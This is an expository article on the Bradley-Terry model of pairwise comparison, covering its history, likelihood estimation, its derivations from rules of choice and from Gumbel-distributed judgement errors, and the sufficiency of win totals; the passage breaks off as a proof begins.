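# The Bradley-Terry model of pairwise comparison: sufficient statistics, maximum entropy and reward modelling

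## The model, its notation and its history

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model for the results of pairwise comparisons, such as games between two players or a taster's choice between two samples of food. It assigns each item a positive number, called its strength. The probability that one item beats another is the first item's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Analysts mostly use the model to estimate the strengths that best account for a record of which item beat which.

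The model is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 for use in taste tests. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used the same formula for chess in the 1920s. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) mentions later uses in journal citations, animal behaviour, wine tasting, university rankings and the choice of fonts. AI developers use the Bradley-Terry model to turn people's choices between two responses from a language model into a score for each response.

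### From a table of results to a scale

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, works through a taste test of four variations of one product, using data that Otto Dykstra published in 1960. Tasters chose between two variations at a time. Each row of the table gives the number of times they preferred one variation to each of the others.

| Sample | over 1 | over 2 | over 3 | over 4 | Wins | Comparisons |
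|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 28 | 15 | 23 | 66 | 251 |
| 2 | 112 | – | 46 | 47 | 205 | 261 |
| 3 | 39 | 17 | – | – | 56 | 117 |
| 4 | 34 | 11 | – | – | 45 | 115 |

Sample 2 is clearly the favourite, but second place is harder to decide. Sample 1 has the next-highest number of wins, but it was in more than twice as many comparisons as sample 3 or sample 4, and it lost more often than it won against each of the others. Dividing wins by comparisons corrects for the unequal number of comparisons and puts sample 1 last, with 26 per cent. However, this percentage ignores how strong the opponents were, and more than half of sample 1's comparisons were against sample 2.

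Tasters never compared samples 3 and 4 directly, so the two can only be ranked by their results against samples 1 and 2. Tasters preferred sample 3 to sample 1 in 39 of 54 comparisons, and sample 4 to sample 1 in 34 of 57. Against sample 2, the figures are 17 of 63 for sample 3 and 11 of 58 for sample 4. Sample 3 won a larger share of comparisons both times, so it is probably the better of the two. A model of pairwise comparison combines the results from all the pairs in this way and gives each sample one number on a common scale.

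Hamilton and colleagues write c_ij for the number of times item i beat item j, so here c_12 = 28 and c_21 = 112. The number of comparisons between the two is m_ij = c_ij + c_ji, which gives m_12 = 140 and m_34 = 0. Together, the m_ij form the schedule. Item i's total wins against all opponents are w_i = Σ_j c_ij, so w_1 = 28 + 15 + 23 = 66. The basic model has no ties. Statisticians usually treat the schedule as fixed before any result is in, and model only how the wins are distributed within it. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that this tacitly assumes that the choice of pairs did not depend on the items' strengths.

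### The formula in two forms

Write p_ij for the probability that item i beats item j in a single comparison. The model gives each item a strength π_i greater than zero (the letter is only a label and has nothing to do with circles) and sets

p_ij = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

An item of strength 4 therefore beats an item of strength 2 with probability 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3, and loses with probability 1/3. Its odds, the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, are 2 to 1. For every pair, the odds equal the ratio of the strengths, so p_ij/p_ji = π_i/π_j.

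It is often easier to work with the log-strength λ_i = log π_i, using natural logarithms, because a log-strength can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by π_i turns it into 1/(1 + π_j/π_i), and the ratio π_j/π_i equals e^(−(λ_i − λ_j)). So

p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^(−(λ_i − λ_j))) = σ(λ_i − λ_j),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through 1/2 at t = 0. For strengths 4 and 2 the log-strengths are about 1.386 and 0.693. They differ by 0.693, e^(−0.693) is 0.5, and 1/(1 + 0.5) is again 2/3. A lead of 1 in log-strength gives a 73 per cent chance of winning and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent, wherever on the scale the pair happens to lie.

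The formula greatly restricts the probabilities. If A beats B two times in three, and B beats C two times in three, their strengths are in the ratio 4:2:1, so A must beat C four times in five. Fang and colleagues note that n items have n(n − 1)/2 pair probabilities, all of which the model generates from n − 1 free numbers. For 100 items, that means 4,950 probabilities from 99 numbers. Because so few numbers determine all the probabilities, we can estimate one for samples 3 and 4, which no taster compared, but real preferences may not fit the pattern.

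### The likelihood

Zermelo used maximum likelihood to estimate strengths from results, as did Bradley and Terry. This method chooses the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

Suppose item i beats item j in two of three independent comparisons, with probability p of winning each one. Two wins and a loss in a particular order then have probability p²(1 − p). This is 0.125 at p = 0.5 and 0.081 at p = 0.9. It peaks at 0.148 when p = 2/3, so 2/3 is the maximum-likelihood estimate of p. Statisticians call p²(1 − p) the likelihood when they hold the results fixed and let p vary. It is the probability of the results for a given p, not the probability that p has that value.

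With more items the likelihood is a longer product of the same kind. Each time i beats j, the product gains a factor π_i/(π_i + π_j). Every win by item i thus puts one π_i in the numerator, whoever the opponent was, and every comparison between i and j puts one (π_i + π_j) in the denominator, whoever won. Collecting the factors gives

L = ∏_i π_i^(w_i) / ∏_(i<j) (π_i + π_j)^(m_ij),

where the upper product runs over all items and the lower one over all pairs. For the taste test this is

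L = π_1^66 π_2^205 π_3^56 π_4^45 / [(π_1 + π_2)^140 (π_1 + π_3)^54 (π_1 + π_4)^57 (π_2 + π_3)^63 (π_2 + π_4)^58].

The separate counts c_ij have dropped out, and only the win totals and the schedule remain. In practice analysts maximise the logarithm of L, which peaks at the same strengths and replaces the products with sums:

log L = Σ_i w_i λ_i − Σ_(i<j) m_ij log(e^(λ_i) + e^(λ_j)).

The strengths that maximise the likelihood generally have no direct formula, so a computer finds them by successive approximation. The table below gives Bradley's estimates of the strengths for the taste test. The last column gives their logarithms, shifted to add up to zero.

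| Sample | Wins | Strength | Log-strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 205 | 0.519 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 56 | 0.229 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 45 | 0.143 | −0.37 |
| 1 | 66 | 0.108 | −0.65 |

Sample 1 has the second-highest number of wins but ranks last. Tasters never compared samples 3 and 4, but the model gives sample 3 a probability of 0.229/(0.229 + 0.143), or about 0.62, of beating sample 4. Bradley also tested the model against a less restrictive one in which each pair has its own probability, and found no reason to doubt the simpler model for these data.

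### Why log-strengths have no natural zero

The four strengths in the table add up to 1 only by convention. Multiplying every strength by ten would leave each probability unchanged. For example, strengths of 4 and 2 give a probability of 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3, and so do strengths of 40 and 20. The likelihood of the 372 comparisons is the product of their probabilities, so it would not change either. The results can therefore determine only the ratios between strengths. Statisticians say that the strengths are identifiable only up to a common factor.

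Multiplying all strengths by a constant adds the same amount to every log-strength, so the zero point of the log scale is arbitrary, much as heights on a map depend on a choice of sea level. The unit is fixed, because a difference of 1 always means odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1.

Anyone who reports strengths has to choose a convention for their scale. Bradley and Terry made the strengths add up to 1. According to Fang and colleagues, common choices now are to make the log-strengths add up to zero or to set one chosen item's log-strength to zero. The choice doesn't change the predicted probabilities, but it does mean that a strength of 0.229 has no meaning by itself. If two groups of items have no comparisons between them, each group has its own zero, and the two scales can't be aligned from the results.

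### Zermelo and the broken-off tournament

Psychologists compared stimuli in pairs long before statisticians took an interest. In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed a theory of these comparisons, in which each stimulus produces a variable sensation on an inner scale and a person reports which of two sensations is greater. Zermelo, better known for set theory, came to pairwise comparison through chess at almost the same time. His paper appeared in 1929, though it is listed under 1928 in his collected works.

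Zermelo's *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (1929, English translation 2001) begins with the usual way of running tournaments at the time. Every player met every other the same number of times, usually twice with alternate colours, and the organisers ranked the players by games won, counting a draw as half a win. He thought this worked very well for a ranking, but "it fails completely for broken-off tournaments", in which some players have played more games than others. Dykstra's tasting experiment had the same difficulty because there were gaps in its schedule.

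Zermelo gave each player an unknown playing strength (*Spielstärke*), assumed that player i beats player j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j), and looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, a commentary on the paper, observes that Zermelo simply asserted this formula, at a time when Thurstone was using the normal distribution for much the same purpose. Zermelo worked out when the maximisation has a proper solution and how to compute it. He also proved that in a complete tournament, where all pairs meet equally often, the strengths put the players in the same order as their win totals. His method therefore agreed with the older method of ranking by win totals wherever that method worked. This agreement counts in the formula's favour, but it gives little reason to believe that chess players win with those probabilities.

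Maximum likelihood was still new. R. A. Fisher had developed it between 1912 and 1925, and it is unclear whether Zermelo knew of this work. Glickman suggests that Zermelo may instead have arrived at the idea through his familiarity with statistical mechanics, which relies on a principle of maximum entropy.

Zermelo used the New York tournament of 1924 as an example, and scaled the players' strengths to add up to 100. Emanuel Lasker, a mathematician and former world champion, had won the tournament. In 1929 Lasker wrote to Zermelo to express his appreciation, and remarked that nobody had applied probability theory to the problem before.

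Hardly anyone else noticed Zermelo's paper. The earliest citation Glickman could find in the literature on paired comparisons is by I. J. Good in 1955. In *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, David and Edwards (2001) credit John Moon and Leo Moser, two mathematicians in Alberta, with bringing the paper to statisticians' attention in the mid-1960s. By then American chess had a rating system by Arpad Elo based on the same model, and the World Chess Federation adopted it in the early 1970s. Elo did not cite Zermelo and may not have known of him. An unsigned note in *Rasch Measurement Transactions*, *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000), attributes the neglect to laborious arithmetic and poor explanation: Zermelo did not stress that the ratio of two strengths is the odds of winning, and he missed that taking logarithms puts the players on a linear scale.

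### Bradley and Terry's taste panels

Bradley and Terry worked on a different problem, statistical methods for taste testing, in Virginia, where food researchers wanted to know whether a change in, say, packaging or storage made a difference that people could taste. *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* (Bradley, 1953) explains why asking tasters for marks on a scale was unsatisfactory. The scales were arbitrary, and one judge would spread marks over the whole range while another kept to a small part of it. Bradley quotes two food researchers, Harrison and Elder, who called such a scale a "rubber yardstick" because they had repeatedly seen the difference between two samples shrink once a third and better sample was served with them. Tasters also tire, which limits how many samples they can judge at a sitting. Choosing between two samples requires no scale and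 takes little effort.

Bradley and Terry mainly wanted to use the choices to test whether the samples differed. Their null hypothesis was that all strengths were equal, and they published tables showing how unlikely a set of win totals would be under this hypothesis. The tables covered small experiments in which judges compared every pair equally often, so Zermelo's difficulty with unequal schedules did not arise. Dykstra later extended the method to unequal schedules.

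Bradley and Terry justified the formula by analogy with the case of two samples, where repeated choices are like tosses of a biased coin. The two probabilities π_1 and π_2 add up to 1, and each measures its sample's worth. For more samples, they kept one such number per sample, still adding up to 1, and postulated that the chances within any pair are in the same ratio as the numbers. Bradley later called this a "heuristic extension" of the two-sample case. In the 1953 paper he set it out as three assumptions: the samples have true ratings, the comparisons are independent, and the formula gives the probability of each choice. He added that the third assumption also helps to specify what a true rating is.

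That introduction is frank, but it doesn't explain why anyone should accept the formula. By then Bradley had also shown, following a suggestion from Fisher, that Thurstone's model yields the same formula if one replaces the normal curve with another of very similar shape. He regarded this as one sufficient ground for the model, but not a necessary one.

The 1952 paper included a small experiment on roast pork. According to *Pork Tasting Data* (2025), the documentation of a data set for the statistical software R, the pigs had eaten corn, corn with a peanut supplement, or corn with a large peanut supplement. Two judges each compared every pair of samples five times, which makes thirty comparisons in all. Bradley gives the win totals and the fitted strengths:

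| Sample | Judge 1: wins | Judge 1: strength | Judge 2: wins | Judge 2: strength | Pooled wins | Pooled strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 7 | 0.53 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.47 | 5 | 0.30 | 12 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.17 | 10 | 0.33 |

In the pooled results alone, the diets appear to make little difference. The test statistic for equal strengths is 1.07, well below the threshold of about 6 at the usual 5 per cent level. With separate strengths for each judge, the statistic is 9.58, just above the corresponding threshold of about 9.5. The first judge almost always rejected the sample that the second liked best, so pooling their results produced three middling strengths that describe neither judge.

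### Many derivations of one formula

In 1957 L. R. Ford proposed the model again, apparently unaware of Zermelo or of Bradley and Terry, and gave a simple condition on the results under which the best-fitting strengths are unique. Two years later the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula from an axiom about how people choose from larger sets, so some writers call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

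Hamilton and colleagues collect more than twenty derivations of the model, including ones based on axioms about odds, maximum entropy, random sensations, sudden-death play-offs and the playground game of conkers. A conference question that the lead author could not answer well prompted the collection: why choose Bradley-Terry over Thurstone's model, when the two usually fit data about equally well? Zermelo's bare assertion and Bradley and Terry's analogy with a coin do not answer it. The later derivations offer reasons, but they start from different premises, and a premise that is reasonable for chess may be false for two people tasting pork. Whether any derivation justifies a particular use of the formula therefore depends on whether its premises hold in that setting.

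## Derivations from rules of choice and from noisy judgement

Two of the oldest kinds of derivation start from assumptions about the chooser. I. J. Good and R. Duncan Luce each proposed a rule for choice probabilities and showed that it leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Thurstone's successors modelled a person who perceives each item's worth with some error, and worked out how often each item would win.

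### Odds that multiply

Good proposed in 1955 that odds should multiply along a chain of items. The odds of i over k should equal the odds of i over j times the odds of j over k:

p_ik/p_ki = (p_ij/p_ji) × (p_jk/p_kj).

If i beats j at odds of 3 to 1, and j beats k at 2 to 1, then i must beat k at 6 to 1, or six times in seven. Statisticians call this property transitivity of odds.

The strengths follow in a few lines. Choose any item r as a reference, and define the strength of every other item as its odds against r, so that π_i = p_ir/p_ri and π_r = 1. The odds of r over k are then 1/π_k. Going from i to k by way of r, Good's rule gives

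p_ik/p_ki = π_i × (1/π_k) = π_i/π_k,

and since p_ik and p_ki add up to 1, p_ik must be π_i/(π_i + π_k). A different choice of reference only multiplies every strength by the same constant. The argument needs no probability to be exactly 0 or 1, because the odds would then be zero or infinite. It also works in reverse: in the Bradley-Terry model the odds are ratios of strengths, and (π_i/π_j) × (π_j/π_k) is π_i/π_k. The rule and the model are therefore the same restriction on pairwise probabilities.

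Good's own proof, as Hamilton and colleagues present it, is longer. He assumed that each item has some kind of strength and that the odds depend on the two items' strengths, then showed that the log odds must be a difference between two numbers, one for each item. The shorter proof doesn't need to assume that strengths exist.

It is less clear why odds should multiply. Hamilton and colleagues begin with the intuition that if j has a better chance against k than against l, any other item i should too, because k is presumably weaker than l. Good's rule guarantees this, but so does any model in which the chance of winning rises with the difference between the two items' positions on a scale, including Thurstone's. The intuition therefore supports putting the items in a consistent order but doesn't determine how the probabilities should combine.

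The mathematician Thomas Jech gave a more specific argument in 1983. Suppose that i and k never meet, but each plays one game against j. Jech counted it as a win for i over k if i beats j and j beats k, and as a win for k over i if k beats j and j beats i. If j beats both or loses to both, there is no verdict. With the odds of 3 to 1 and 2 to 1 from above, i gets the verdict with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, and k gets it with probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. The odds between them are 6 to 1, as in Good's rule. Jech called this the "one and only one correct way" to compare records in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues consider a little bold. His argument defines a sensible verdict from indirect evidence, but it can't show that i and k would produce the same odds if they played each other, because one player's style may happen to trouble another.

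### Cycles in both directions

Multiplying out the fractions in Good's rule gives an equivalent condition:

p_ij p_jk p_ki = p_ik p_kj p_ji.

The left side is the probability that three independent comparisons form a cycle in which i beats j, j beats k and k beats i, and the right side is the probability of the reverse cycle. Luce and Patrick Suppes called this equality the product rule. It also follows if win totals contain all the information about the strengths.

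The product rule allows cycles but requires both directions to be equally likely. With three equally strong items, each direction has probability 1/8, so a cycle occurs a quarter of the time. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with probability 0.6 each, that cycle has probability 0.216 and its reverse 0.064, so no strengths can reproduce these probabilities. Hamilton and colleagues mention that some writers call the condition "arbitrage free", by analogy with currency trading. If exchange rates are consistent, a trader who changes pounds into dollars, dollars into yen and yen back into pounds ends up with the original sum.

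Any three items with results for all three pairs provide a test of Good's rule. In Dykstra's taste test, tasters preferred sample 2 to sample 3 by 46 to 17 (odds of 2.7) and sample 3 to sample 1 by 39 to 15 (odds of 2.6). By Good's rule, the odds of sample 2 over sample 1 should be about 7. The observed result was 112 to 28, or odds of 4. Going through sample 4 instead gives 6.3, which is also too high. But chance could easily produce gaps of this size. The natural logarithm of the ratio of predicted to observed odds, 7 to 4, is 0.56, with a standard error of about 0.47 for these counts. This is consistent with the result of Bradley's overall test.

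### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 Luce approached the problem through choices from sets of any size. Write p_S(i) for the probability that someone offered the set S chooses item i, and let T be the full set of items. Luce's choice axiom is that, for every set S and every item i in it,

p_S(i) = p_T(i) / Σ_(k in S) p_T(k).

When some options disappear, the probabilities of the others all grow by the same factor, so that they add up to 1. Suppose diners choose fish, pasta and curry with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the kitchen runs out of curry, the axiom gives fish a probability of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and pasta 0.375. The odds of fish over pasta stay at 5 to 3. The odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

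The Bradley-Terry model follows from the axiom if the strength π_i is defined as p_T(i), the probability of choosing i from the full set T. When S contains only i and j, the axiom becomes p_ij = π_i/(π_i + π_j). For a larger set, the probability of choosing an item is its share of the set's total strength.

Luce defended the axiom by considering choices made in stages. A diner might first narrow the menu T to a few dishes S and then choose one of them. The probability of narrowing the menu to S and then choosing i is p_S(i) × Σ_(k in S) p_T(k). Luce argued that, for a simple decision, this product should be the same whichever S the diner used. When S is the whole menu, the product is p_T(i), so it must equal p_T(i) for every other S too, which is the axiom. He thought the argument would probably fail for complex decisions, where the final choice is likely to depend on how the person groups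 the options.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The best-known objection to the axiom concerns options that resemble each other. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* gives a version in which commuters can travel by car or by bus, both take the same time, and half of the commuters drive. Suppose some of the buses are red and others blue, and the two colours count as separate options. The axiom keeps the odds of car over red bus at 1 to 1. The blue bus takes the same time, so the odds of car over blue bus are also 1 to 1. Each of the three options then has a probability of 1/3.

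This would mean that a sixth of all commuters stop driving because some buses were repainted. But commuters who don't care about the colour of a bus would still divide evenly between car and bus, with 1/2 choosing the car and 1/4 choosing each colour of bus.

McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, attributes the general objection to the economist Gerard Debreu, who raised it in 1960. In McFadden's own example, the options are a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. People are evenly divided between any two of these, so all three pairwise probabilities are 1/2. When people can choose from all three, half take the pony and a quarter take each bicycle.

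In this example, the Bradley-Terry model fits the pairs perfectly with three equal strengths, but the choices among three options violate Luce's axiom. The axiom therefore assumes more than pairwise data can show. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, observe that the classical derivations use the choice axiom when data exist for every possible set of options, and the product rule when they exist only for pairs. The product rule is the weaker assumption, and it is enough for someone who collects only pairwise comparisons.

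Similarity can also lead to wrong predictions for pairs. Suppose that two bicycles are identical except that one has a bell, and that people prefer it to the plain one at odds of 99 to 1. If they are evenly divided between the plain bicycle and the pony, Good's rule gives the bicycle with the bell odds of 99 to 1 over the pony. But a bell would hardly change the minds of almost everyone who wanted a pony. McFadden's account of the pony example explains the error. People choose between a pony and a bicycle largely by how they feel about animals and machines, but those feelings cancel out between two bicycles, so a small advantage can decide the choice.

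McFadden adds that the difficulty affects any model that gives each option one average value and ignores how similar the options are, not only Luce's formula. Fang and colleagues note that analysts often use the axiom anyway because it makes the mathematics tractable.

### Impressions with random errors

In Thurstone's theory, item i has a true worth λ_i, and a person who examines it forms an impression b_i = λ_i + ε_i, with random error ε_i. The person chooses i over j if b_i is larger than b_j. In the simplest version, the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every item. Then i wins whenever ε_j − ε_i is less than λ_i − λ_j, so the probability of winning depends only on the difference in worth. The distribution of the errors determines the exact formula.

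The errors can also come from differences between people. McFadden points out that the mathematics is the same if each person has fixed tastes and the experimenter draws a new person at random for each comparison. The error is then the amount by which that person's liking for the item differs from the average.

Thurstone assumed that the errors follow the normal (Gaussian) distribution. If each has standard deviation s, the difference between two independent errors is also normal, with standard deviation s√2. This gives

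p_ij = Φ((λ_i − λ_j)/(s√2)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t. This is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which also carries the name of the statistician Frederick Mosteller. Statisticians describe such models by their link function, which turns a probability of winning back into a difference in strength. Thurstone-Mosteller has the probit link, the inverse of Φ, while Bradley-Terry has the logit link, log(p/(1 − p)).

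To obtain the Bradley-Terry model, replace the normal distribution with the Gumbel distribution, in which an error is less than x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Its curve is lopsided, with a steep left side and a long tail to the right, so unusually high impressions are more common than unusually low ones. (Some authors call it the double exponential distribution, and McFadden calls it the Weibull distribution, a name that usually refers to something else.)

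With Gumbel errors, the impression of item i is less than x with probability

F_i(x) = exp(−e^(−(x − λ_i))) = exp(−π_i e^(−x)),

because e^(λ_i) is π_i. Differentiating gives its density, π_i e^(−x) exp(−π_i e^(−x)). For i to win with an impression of x, the impression of j must be below x, which has probability F_j(x). Adding up over every possible x,

p_ij = ∫ exp(−π_j e^(−x)) π_i e^(−x) exp(−π_i e^(−x)) dx
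= π_i ∫ e^(−x) exp(−(π_i + π_j) e^(−x)) dx,

where x runs from minus infinity to infinity. Now substitute u = e^(−x), which runs from infinity down to 0. The factor e^(−x) dx becomes −du, and reversing the limits removes the minus sign:

p_ij = π_i ∫ e^(−(π_i + π_j)u) du = π_i/(π_i + π_j),

with u running from 0 to infinity. If i has several rivals, the calculation has one factor F_j(x) for each of them, and the sum in the exponent includes all their strengths. The probability of choosing i is then its share of the total strength. Independent Gumbel errors therefore produce Luce's axiom for sets of every size, as Eric Holman and Anthony Marley showed in the 1960s.

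### When the errors must be Gumbel

Thurstone was open to distributions other than the normal, and wrote in 1927 that "triangular and other forms of distribution might be tried". But the Gumbel distribution became prominent only in 1928, through Fisher and L. H. C. Tippett's work on the largest of many random values, and it would have seemed an odd choice without some reason to expect it.

W. A. Thompson and J. Singh proposed such a reason in 1967. They supposed, according to Hamilton and colleagues, that a sensation results from many independent stimuli. If the sensation is the average of the stimuli, it is approximately normal by the central limit theorem, and the Thurstone-Mosteller model follows. If the sensation is the strongest of the stimuli, its limiting distribution can only be Gumbel, Weibull or Fréchet, by a similar theorem about maxima, and all three lead to the Bradley-Terry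 model. The Gumbel is the most important, because it is the limit when the stimuli themselves are normal, lognormal, logistic or exponential.

The choice between the two models thus depends on whether a taster's liking for a piece of pork reflects the average of many small signals or only the strongest one. Either is conceivable, and the taster reports only which piece is better, not how the liking arose.

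Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, worked out how much can be inferred about the errors from choices. For pairs, Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick had already shown that Thurstone's theory with independent, identically distributed errors agrees with Bradley-Terry exactly when the difference between two errors follows the logistic curve. Gumbel errors have this property, and so do errors from a Gumbel distribution reversed left to right, with its long tail towards low values. Yellott describes another example, by the mathematician R. G. Laha, which takes at least a page to write down and has no appeal as a theory of choice. So even perfect knowledge of every pairwise probability would not establish that the errors are Gumbel. It could establish that they are normal, because the difference between two independent, identically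 distributed errors is normal only if the errors themselves are.

Yellott proved that if the errors are independent and have the same distribution, and choices from both pairs and triples satisfy Luce's axiom, then the errors must be Gumbel. The condition on triples is needed because reversed Gumbel errors give the same probabilities as Gumbel errors for pairs, but different ones for triples. For example, suppose three items have strengths 2, 1 and 1. With either distribution, the strongest item beats each of the others with probability 2/3. When all three are available, the probability of choosing the strongest is 2/4 = 0.5 with Gumbel errors and 0.533 with reversed Gumbel errors.

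Yellott initially conjectured that choices among three items identify the shape of the errors in every model of this kind. He later found a counterexample, but the theorem about Luce's axiom does not depend on the conjecture.

The reversed curve also explains a paradox that Luce noticed in 1959. If people choose the worst item instead of the best, it seems natural that their choices should also follow Luce's axiom, with each strength replaced by its inverse. For strengths of 2, 1 and 1, the inverses are 1/2, 1 and 1, so people should pick the strongest item as the worst one time in five. But if they pick the item with the smallest impression and the errors are Gumbel, they do so one time in six. Picking the smallest impression is the same as reversing every impression and picking the largest, which also reverses the error distribution. Yellott notes that the two kinds of choice agree if people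 reverse only the true worths and leave the errors alone. This resolves the paradox mathematically, though it is hard to see why a person's errors would behave like that. The problem never arises with only two items, because choosing the worse one also identifies the better one.

Yellott also derived Gumbel errors from a premise weaker than Luce's axiom. Suppose someone is choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. It seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should stay the same if each drink is replaced by the same number of identical copies. Among Thurstone models with independent errors, only those with Gumbel errors guarantee this.

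The reason is that, with k cups of coffee, only the most attractive cup matters. The largest of k errors must therefore have the same distribution as a single error, apart from a shift that is the same for every drink. The largest of k independent Gumbel errors is less than x with probability

[exp(−e^(−x))]^k = exp(−k e^(−x)) = exp(−e^(−(x − log k))),

which is the original distribution moved up by log k. The largest of k normal errors varies less than a single one, so the most popular drink would become more popular as the number of cups grew.

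The premise is attractive, but the model's assumption of independent errors is odd, because it means that the person forms a new impression of every cup even though the cups are identical. Someone in no mood for coffee would be equally unenthusiastic about all of them, just as a commuter who dislikes buses dislikes buses of both colours.

### How similar the two models are in practice

Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller fit most data about equally well because their pairwise predictions are almost identical, as a table in Luce's 1959 book showed. With a suitable choice of scale, the logistic and normal curves never differ by more than about 0.01. Yellott mentions another example. In 1969, Richard Dawkins published extensive data on pairwise choices and a model in which an animal can choose an item only when a fluctuating level of excitation exceeds that item's threshold. Dawkins's model,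 Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller all fitted the data very well.

Each model has its own rule for calculating the probability that A beats C from the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats C. Bradley-Terry multiplies the odds, while Thurstone-Mosteller adds the probits. In Dawkins's model, if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, the probability that C beats A is twice the product of the probabilities that C beats B and that B beats A. The table shows the probability that A beats C when A beats B as often as B beats C.

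| A beats B, and B beats C | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone-Mosteller | Dawkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.806 | 0.778 |
| 0.750 | 0.900 | 0.911 | 0.875 |
| 0.900 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.980 |

In the top row, Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller differ by just over half a percentage point. Even if the other two probabilities were known exactly, this difference would reach two standard errors only after about 20,000 comparisons of A and C. Few experiments on taste or preference are close to that size.

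The models' predictions differ much more for rare upsets. Suppose four players form a chain in which each beats the next nine times in ten. The weakest then beats the strongest once in 730 games under Bradley-Terry, but about once in 16,600 under Thurstone-Mosteller. An analyst who wants only a ranking, or predictions for fairly even contests, can safely use either model. The choice of curve matters when someone uses results from close contests to predict very unequal ones.

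### Beliefs about the chooser

Justifying the model by Good's rule requires assuming that people's odds are consistent. This assumption involves no theory of how people decide, and pairwise comparisons can test it. If every pair of n items is observed, there are (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent conditions to check, or 4,851 for 100 items. Luce's axiom also assumes that the odds between two items stay the same when other options are available, which pairwise comparisons cannot test.

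Deriving the model from noisy judgement requires assuming that the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution, usually by giving each error a Gumbel distribution. A normal distribution gives nearly the same probabilities in most comparisons, so the shape matters less than the assumptions that the errors are independent and have the same spread for every item.

The bicycle example shows why it matters that the errors are independent. If a person's enthusiasm for cycling raises or lowers their impression of both bicycles together, the effect cancels out when they choose between the bicycles, but not when they choose between a bicycle and a pony. The choice probabilities can then be far from those of any Bradley-Terry model, even if each item's error on its own has exactly a Gumbel distribution.

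## Why win totals as a sufficient statistic single out the model

Thurstone, Luce and Good began with the person or process that produces a result. In 1963 Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber began instead with the usual way of summarising results, counting wins. They proved that, under a few conditions, the Bradley-Terry model is the only one in which the win totals are a sufficient statistic, meaning that they contain all the information in the results about the strengths.

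### What sufficiency means

If a player with a fixed chance p of winning each game wins two games out of three, the loss could have come first, second or third. Given two wins, each of these orders has probability 1/3, whether p is 0.2 or 0.9. Knowing the order therefore wouldn't help to estimate p, so the number of wins is sufficient.

A statistic is sufficient if, given its value, the probabilities of the remaining details don't depend on the model's parameters. Someone with only the player's total could pick one of the three orders at random, and the invented record would be as useful as the real one for estimating p. *Why Fuss about Statistical Sufficiency?* gives an example in which an examining board passes or fails each candidate on a single answer. When a new scoring machine reports only the number of right answers, the board simulates the missing answer from that score and the difficulty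 of the question. In the long run, its decisions are just as accurate as before.

A statistic is sufficient only relative to a model. If the player tires during the match, p falls from game to game, and the order of the results becomes informative.

The usual way to check for sufficiency is the factorisation test. A statistic T is sufficient if and only if the probability of the data x can be written as

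g(T(x), θ) × h(x),

where θ stands for the parameters. The parameters may interact with the data only through T, and h collects whatever doesn't involve them.

The complete data are always a sufficient statistic, so sufficiency is interesting only when the summary is shorter. *Sufficient and Necessary Statistics* (Van der Linden, 1992) describes shortening the summary by merging numbers until any further merging would lose information. Statisticians call the result a minimal sufficient statistic.

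### Win totals under the Bradley-Terry model

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of a table of results is the likelihood L given earlier, multiplied for each pair by a factor (m_ij choose c_ij), the number of orders in which i could have won c_ij of its m_ij comparisons with j. These factors don't depend on the strengths, so their product is h, and L is g. Besides the strengths, L contains only the win totals and the schedule, so the win totals are sufficient when the schedule is fixed in advance.

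In Dykstra's taste test, tasters compared five pairs of samples, so five numbers record the results if the schedule is known. The four win totals must add up to 372, so any three of them determine the fourth. Under the model, reducing the five numbers to three loses no information about the strengths.

The logarithm of g is the sum of each item's win total times its log-strength, minus a function of the log-strengths alone. A set of distributions with this form is an exponential family, and *Wilks' theorems in the β-model* (2022) describes the win totals as its natural sufficient statistic.

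The Thurstone-Mosteller model lacks this property. Suppose three players each play each other once and finish with one win each. Either A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, or all three results went the other way. Under Bradley-Terry these two cycles are equally likely, whatever the players' strengths. Under Thurstone-Mosteller, if A beats B with probability 0.9 and B beats C with probability 0.9, then C beats A with probability of only about 0.0052, so the first cycle has probability 0.0042 and the second 0.0099. Given that the players finished level, the chance that it was the first cycle is 30 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if they were equally strong. The direction of the cycle therefore contains information about the strengths that the win totals miss.

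### Reversing a cycle

Bühlmann and Huber's *Pairwise Comparison and Ranking in Tournaments* (1963) proves the converse, that the model must be Bradley-Terry if win totals are sufficient. The proof below follows Hamilton and colleagues' version, with one step added.

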